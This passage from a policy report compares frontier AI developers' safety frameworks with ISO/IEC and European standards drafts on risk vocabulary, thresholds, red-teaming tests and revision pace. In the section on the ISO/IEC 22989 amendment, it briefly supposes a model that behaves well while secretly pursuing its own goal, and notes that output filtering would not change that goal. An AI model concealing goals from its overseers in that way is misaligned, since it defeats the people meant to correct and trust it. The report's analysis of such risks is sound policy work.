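| Event | Creating a known threat | Making or obtaining a weapon and deploying it | Left to the reference scenarios |
| Consequence | None in the tier | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | Harm at a severe scale |
| Likelihood | None in the tier | None in the threshold | Part of "expected harm" |
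| Baseline | Tools available in 2021 | None in the threshold | A world without generative AI |

All three thresholds describe a model that helps someone without elite skills to make a weapon, but the same model could reach one and not the others. Suppose a model helped beginners grow a pathogen but gave them no help with releasing it. It could reach OpenAI's tier, since the beginners would have created the threat. Anthropic's evaluators might decide that it had not reached theirs, which includes deploying the weapon. Google DeepMind's evaluators would have to estimate how much harm to expect, and a pathogen that nobody can spread might not cause enough to reach the threshold.

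Google DeepMind's threshold is also the only one of the three that combines probability and severity, as the harm sense of risk does. The company doesn't publish a figure for "severe", so an outsider can't repeat the judgement.

The baselines vary even within a company. For new kinds of weapons, Anthropic compares its models with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Google DeepMind measures uplift against a world without generative AI, but it also considers what other companies' models can do when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk. A Google DeepMind model could therefore reach the threshold because it helps far more than a search engine, and still be released because a competitor has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

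Anthropic also allows such arguments, but if a comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and an independent trust must both approve the risk report, and the report must explain the comparison. That explanation comes close to the disclosure of baselines that Ziosi and colleagues recommend.

### Why so few ISO words appear

Cost explains very little of why developers don use the standards' terms more in their own documents. OpenAI and Anthropic have both paid for audits against ISO/IEC 42001, and copies of the standards are inexpensive. Getting permission to reprint passages could be a small nuisance, but developers don't need permission to use terms such as "risk criteria".

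The newness of the standards better explains why the first frameworks didn't use their terms than why the current ones don't. Companies invented most of their terms in 2023 and 2024, when ISO/IEC 42001 was new or unpublished. But Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in February 2026, three years after ISO/IEC 23894 came out, and still chose its own terms. Habit is probably a more important reason. Once engineers have built tests around a threshold, changing the terms takes effort and confuses people, and OpenAI's reuse of its old biological threshold suggests that such wording tends to persist.

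Poor fit explains much of why developers make little use of the ISO terms. The standards have no term for a dangerous ability, which is what all these frameworks measure. Anthropic also abandoned fixed lists of safeguards for future models as "overly rigid" and now wants developers to make a strong argument that a model is safe enough, which doesn't require an agreed list of controls. But poor fit isn't the whole explanation, because developers also don't use the ISO terms that would suit them. "Hazard", a potential source of harm, would describe a model that can design pathogens, and "risk criteria" would suit any company that has to decide what risk it will accept.

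Companies may also avoid the term "risk criteria" because using it would invite readers to ask what their criteria were. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both refer repeatedly to "acceptable" levels of risk, but neither says what probability would be too high. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) found that five companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits. The companies can fairly answer that nobody yet knows how to calculate the probabilities well. Google DeepMind admits that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

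Legal caution is the explanation that best fits how developers cite the standards. It would explain why OpenAI wrote "informed by", and why two companies keep their own policies separate from the documents they write for regulators. The evidence is circumstantial, since no company has explained its choice of verb. Caution could also lead a developer to mention standards, because SB 53 gives it a reason to do so as well as a reason not to promise too much about them.

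The most convincing explanation for the vocabulary itself is that developers inherited it from other fields. The language of red teams, threat models and weight theft comes from security, and Anthropic's safety levels came from biosafety. Developers also learn from one another. In a footnote, Google DeepMind lists the works that inform its framework, which come from the British government, METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum, but not from any standards body.

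Stelling and colleagues observe that legislation now uses company frameworks as a source and a point of reference. OpenAI's policy, in turn, includes crimes defined in Californian law and European risk categories. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) describes the result as a "recognisable documentary grammar" in which a concern about a model's capabilities passes through thresholds, tests, safeguards and internal review before the public hears about it.

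Developers who have to meet both California's and the EU's requirements are already converging on "systemic risk", "risk tiers" and "acceptance determination". These terms compete with the ISO/IEC vocabulary, and developers have a legal reason to keep using them. Anyone who wants the ISO/IEC terms to spread would probably get further by persuading the people who revise the EU code than by persuading companies one at a time.

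### Inside the companies

Staff may use the standards more than the public frameworks suggest. To get its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, Anthropic had to set risk criteria and write a Statement of Applicability for whatever part of the company the certificate covers, so some of its staff have presumably worked with the standard's terms. But the people who test whether models can help with bioweapons may never have seen those documents, and may not know the standard even if the compliance team knows it well.

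A company could also publish an orderly sequence from risk identification to acceptance while its managers actually decide over a weekend, with the launch date already fixed. The frameworks leave room for judgement in this decision. OpenAI uses a "holistic judgment" of the evidence to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, and it keeps a written justification for accepting the risk. That justification would show which terms people used when the decision was hard.

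Some outsiders see more than the public does. Under SB 53, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Anthropic shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees and, in some cases, with outside reviewers who publish their comments. Its policy doesn't commit it to publishing the annual check on its procedures. A frontier developer's certification auditors have probably seen the most ISO vocabulary in use there, but they have to keep what they learn confidential.

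## New standards being drafted for frontier AI

Anyone can follow a new standard while a committee is still writing it, because standards bodies announce their projects and publish or sell many of the drafts. A project needs supporters before it can start, so the list of projects is a fair guide to what standards writers think is missing. Comments and ballots can still change the wording, so the list doesn't reliably show what the final standards will say.

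| Project | Sponsor | Subject | Latest public stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989, Amendment 1 | SC 42 | Generative AI terms | Enquiry vote closed, November 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 22989, Amendment 2 | SC 42 | Not announced | Work began, October 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | SC 42, proposed by Singapore | Benchmarking and red teaming of chatbots | Working group draft, by June 2026 |
| Safety of AI models, systems and applications | SC 42 | As in the title | Preliminary work, May 2026 |
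| prEN 18228 | CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Risk management for the EU AI Act | German comment period closed, November 2026 |
| INCITS 594202x | INCITS, with the Frontier Model Forum's support | Unique risks from frontier AI | Call for participants, June 2026 |
| Testing standard | NIST | Testing and evaluation of AI | Outline, September 2025 |
| Appia specifications | Linux Foundation and 13 companies | Criteria for assessing AI | Foundation launched, June 2026 |

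### Generative AI terms for ISO/IEC 22989

The first amendment is the most advanced of the SC 42 projects. National bodies voted on the draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), from 25 August to 17 November 2025. The catalogue entry, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 1* (2025), lists the close of voting as the latest stage.

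The draft has 17 new definitions, including "AI model", "large language model", "prompt" and "token". It defines a foundation model as an AI model that people can use for, or readily adapt to, "a wide range of tasks in one or more domains". The 2022 edition has a term for machine learning models but none for general-purpose ones. A rule about foundation models would exclude a simple spam filter, but it would still cover many harmless models because the definition sets no minimum level of ability.

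None of the 17 definitions is in the trustworthiness group, which contains the entry for risk. Capability, misuse, harm and loss of control would still have no entries after the amendment.

The closest thing to a new safety term is in the explanatory text, which describes AI alignment as the effort to bring "AI system use and outcomes" into line with human values, expectations and objectives. "Safety alignment" is the part that puts safeguards into the system and its use. Safety researchers, by contrast, usually use "alignment" to refer to whether the model itself pursues what its developers intended.

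The difference matters for severe risks. If an obedient chatbot gives a terrorist accurate help, the draft's description makes this a failure of alignment because neither the use nor the outcome fits human values, whereas most researchers would call it misuse. Under the draft, a model that behaves well while secretly pursuing its own goal would arguably count as aligned until the outcomes went wrong. Filtering that model's answers would count as safety alignment, even though the hidden goal would be unchanged. SC 42 has recognized that developers use the word "alignment", but its description of the term would confuse them.

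DIN's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* lists 26 October 2025 as the start date of a second amendment, three weeks before voting on the first one closed. The committee probably already knew by then that the first amendment would leave things out, but the document doesn't give the scope of the second.

### Tests for chatbots and the safety of models

SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems* reports that Singapore proposed ISO/IEC TS 42119-8. DIN's *Testing of AI* gives 12 September 2025 as the date work began, and ISO's *Testing of AI — Part 8* reports that a working group has prepared a draft. The specification covers systems that take text prompts and answer in text.

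*Testing of AI — Part 8*, a proposal published by Britain's national standards body, BSI, describes current test methods as fragmented and states that model developers are among those asking for standard ones. It focuses on benchmarking and red teaming. Benchmarking scores a system against a target that the testers set in advance. In red teaming, people or other models write adversarial prompts to find a system's weaknesses and "potential for misuse".

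That phrase could cover help with a nerve agent, but the proposal names milder risks: hallucination, toxic language, misinformation, bias and leaks of sensitive data. The proposal also rules out figures such as a minimum number of prompts, so a developer that tried 50 prompts and one that tried 50,000 might both conform. Attacks such as data poisoning are outside the scope. An agent that runs commands on a company's servers isn't obviously a text-to-text system, so the tests may not cover loss of control.

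A companion document, ISO/IEC's *Testing of AI — Part 7*, will give guidance on red teaming for AI systems of any kind. Its scope includes identifying risks and "attack vectors". SC 42 registered the document in April 2025.

SC 42's preliminary work item on the safety of AI models, systems and applications could come closer to frontier risk. Z/Yen reported in May 2026 that James Gealy, the SaferAI employee who edits 42119-8, is leading it. SaferAI has modelled how frontier models could amplify cyberattacks, so he knows the subject. The title is also promising because it lists models separately from systems, while the existing definitions mostly describe systems. But the project is still preliminary and may never produce a standard.

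### Europe's risk management standard

The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, for standards to support the EU AI Act. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, is writing one on risk management, prEN 18228. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* reproduces the opening of the May 2026 draft, including many of its definitions.

The draft covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and its scope states that it "is not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". It defines risk in terms of harm, using the wording of Guide 51 verbatim, and also defines "hazard" and "hazardous situation". The scope and definitions answer the Joint Research Centre's objection to ISO/IEC 23894, and would give a frontier developer several of the terms that ISO/IEC 22989 lacks.

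JTC 21 changed Guide 51's definition of harm by removing damage to property and the environment and adding interference with fundamental rights. Rigging an election with AI would therefore probably count as harm even if nobody was hurt. A wrecked power grid still counts where it can injure people or interfere with their rights.

The committee also added a note to the AI Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse, specifying that such misuse "can be intentional or unintentional". Engineers have often used the phrase to refer to misuse by careless workers. With this note, a company can't easily argue that the phrase excludes misuse by criminals.

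The draft is less helpful on dangerous abilities. It defines performance as "ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose", which doesn't cover a chatbot's ability to help make pathogens, since no chatbot is sold for that purpose. An evaluator could record such an ability under "identification of the AI system's characteristics related to risks", but would have to supply a term for it. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the draft requires criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't set any level.

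It also starts from an intended purpose, as the ISO/IEC standards do, so the code of practice remains the more relevant European text for frontier developers.

### The American projects

INCITS 594202x, *Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI*, is the only one of the eight projects with "frontier AI" in its title. INCITS is an American standards developer for information technology. In its announcement, ANSI describes the scope as the full risk management life cycle for the most advanced general-purpose systems and names "advanced cybersecurity or biological threats". Those are the two areas where the ISO/IEC standards had no usable term for the model's ability, so the scope suggests that the project's backers see the same gap.

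Supporters of the INCITS project include Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum. ANSI scheduled a session on the project for 29 July 2026, with Meserole as moderator and speakers from Microsoft, NIST and the Berkeley centre that produced the Berkeley profile. INCITS does not appear to have released a draft, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether it will use ISO terms or those of the safety frameworks.

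The Forum's comments on another project give some idea of what its members want. NIST has been preparing a "zero draft" on testing and evaluation, which it develops with public comments and then offers to a standards body as a starting point. The draft was still an outline when the Frontier Model Forum (2025) responded on 12 September.

The Forum asked for a separate appendix on advanced general-purpose AI, with definitions that distinguish models from systems. It argued that testers can list what could go wrong with a model that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays, because its inputs and outputs are narrow, but can't do this for a general-purpose model. It also wanted people with advanced degrees and laboratory experience to help assess biological risks. ISO/IEC 42006 does not require auditors to have this expertise.

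The Forum's recommendation on marginal risk is more debatable. It says evaluators should consider a model's risk "relative to other available applications and resources, including non-AI tools". That wording lets evaluators compare a model with a competitor's chatbot as well as with a textbook. A standard that used it without fixing a baseline would not address the "risk creep" that the Forum has warned of.

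### Appia

The Appia Foundation will write specifications for checking whether AI models and products meet existing standards and rules. The Linux Foundation (2026), which supports open-source software, launched it on 17 June with 13 members, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI but not Anthropic or Meta.

One layer of specifications will contain requirements and guidance, and the other will help assessors check them. Evidence is meant to be reusable down the supply chain, so if a developer has shown that its model meets the relevant module, a tutoring company that builds on the model can reuse the result and test only its own additions. This suits frontier AI because the tutoring company has no practical way to test whether the model would help with biological weapons.

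OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the aim as a "shared technical language" that would let national and international institutions trust each other's work. OpenAI wants the specifications to turn international standards into practical criteria, so people who never buy an ISO document could still learn ISO terms through Appia.

It is unclear whether Appia will deal with catastrophic risk. At the launch, Ann O'Leary of OpenAI spoke of turning "emerging frontier AI practices" into specifications, while Craig Shank, Appia's executive director, talked about loans, schools and jobs. The launch announcement proposed no risk terms.

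### How often each side revises

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* describes the ISO/IEC process as slow, which is a particular problem for AI, and notes that committees typically revise a standard every five years. Developers plan to update their safety frameworks more often than that, and METR lists an intention to update the policy periodically among the frameworks' common elements.

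| Document | From | To | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Published, July 2022 | First amendment, European edition forecast for March 2027 | 56 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Project plan, October 2020 | Published, December 2023 | 38 |
| European risk management standard | Project began, April 2024 | Publication forecast for March 2027 | 35 |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | First version, December 2023 | Second version, April 2025 | 16 |
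| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | First version, September 2023 | Version 3.0, February 2026 | 29, for two new generations |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | Version 3.0, September 2025 | Version 3.1, April 2026 | 7 |

A developer that replaced its framework at OpenAI's pace could do so three times before SC 42 finished adding generative AI terms to its vocabulary. Anthropic went from version 3.0 to version 3.4 in five months. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) dates the European project from 9 April 2024. The project reached its enquiry almost 15 months late. A separate entry, also titled *AI Risk Management* (DIN, 2026), shows that Germans could comment until 11 November 2026, less than five months before the forecast publication.

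The comparison makes the developers look somewhat better than they should. A company can revise its framework whenever its leaders agree, and the revision can weaken it, as Stelling and colleagues found. A vocabulary also needs to change less often than a test. The meaning of "hazard" has not changed since 2022, but a virology benchmark from that year would be nearly useless now.

Standards bodies can also reach consensus quickly when a law depends on the standard. JTC 21's quality management standard went to enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to CEN's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025). Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the standard's citation in the EU's Official Journal on 19 October 2026, less than a year later and before the publication date CEN had forecast.

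To speed up its work, JTC 21 adopted a calendar under which the time for resolving comments is "strictly timeboxed", according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, the European trade union confederation. These deadlines probably disadvantage small organizations most, because a large company can assign several people to answer comments quickly.

### The argument over consensus

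Supporters of consensus argue first that it gives standards legitimacy. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* argues that people will trust a standard only if a broad range of interested parties helped make it, and that the relevant countries must endorse it. Rohit Israni, who chairs the INCITS committee on AI, calls standardization "the bridge between breakthrough innovation and public trust". The Frontier Model Forum argues that models used worldwide need global standards.

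The strongest practical argument for European standards is their legal force. A company that follows one cited in the Official Journal is presumed to comply with the matching requirements of the law. No developer's own framework has that effect. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the amended Act takes full effect in 2028, so even a late risk management standard could arrive in time.

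Critics of the process mostly want other work to come before formal standards. Britain's AI Security Institute found in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that recent progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk. It plans to work with developers on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards". O'Leary argued that work in the Linux Foundation's open tradition could advance "with greater speed, transparency, and accountability".

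Governments can also negotiate directly with companies. Stan (2026), in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, reported that the United States was negotiating voluntary standards for releasing advanced models in July 2026. By mid-October the White House and some leading companies had released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called it "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, though one that left questions open. Such texts can be agreed in months, partly because only a few parties have to agree.

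Dilution is harder to prove than slowness because outsiders rarely see what a committee removed. The paper on safety institutes rates the globally inclusive model low on expertise, which could lead to weaker standards. The European draft specifies no acceptable level of risk, and the chatbot proposal specifies no minimum number of prompts. These omissions are consistent with dilution but don't prove it. The drafters may have had good technical reasons, since one figure would hardly suit both a hospital tool and a coding agent.

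Critics also fear industry influence on consensus bodies. The paper on safety institutes warns of industry capture. On 27 November, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). But the quicker routes give companies at least as much influence, whereas in a consensus body a national body can outvote a company's employee. Appia's founding members include developers whose models assessors would check, an insurer, and Nemko Digital (2026), which describes itself as "helping shape the framework" and whose parent company sells testing and certification.

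### Feeding an international standard or competing with it

INCITS 594202x could become an international standard fairly easily. INCITS also organizes American participation in JTC 1, the parent of SC 42, so many of the same people would be involved. The United States could propose the text to SC 42 as a new project, or use the ISO and IEC fast-track procedure, which lets a country submit an existing standard directly to the enquiry vote, skipping the years of drafting.

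The Forum similarly recommended that NIST's testing draft become guidance that "extends, rather than displaces" established standards, and it suggested sending the result to SC 42. Appia's work could also go to ISO, because its host within the Linux Foundation has taken specifications there before. One of these, SPDX, a format for listing software components, became ISO/IEC 5962 in 2021.

A national or regional standard can also be established before an international one and remain in place. Smith noted in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that Europe's own quality management standard had overtaken an ISO/IEC draft on its way to the ballot. Once CEN and CENELEC adopt a European standard, members in 34 countries, including Britain and Türkiye, must adopt it unaltered as a national standard. Many of those countries also vote in SC 42, where ten negative votes out of 39 could block an American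 text with a conflicting definition of risk.

Such a conflict is quite possible. In the earlier laboratory example, 22% of beginners succeeded with a company's new model and 25% with a competitor's existing one. If the INCITS standard accepted the competitor's model as a baseline, the company could report that its own model added no risk. Under the European draft, the company would have to judge whether all the risk that remained after its safeguards was acceptable, and it could truthfully conclude that it was not.

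World Trade Organization rules favor international standards, generally requiring governments to base technical regulations on a relevant one where it exists. SC 42 has no such standard for frontier risk, so for now Europe and the United States are free to write their own. Overlap in personnel may keep the texts closer than the procedures would. Gealy, who co-edits the European standard and leads SC 42's preliminary work on model safety, could carry the term "hazard" and the harm-based meaning of risk from one to the other if the other countries agree.
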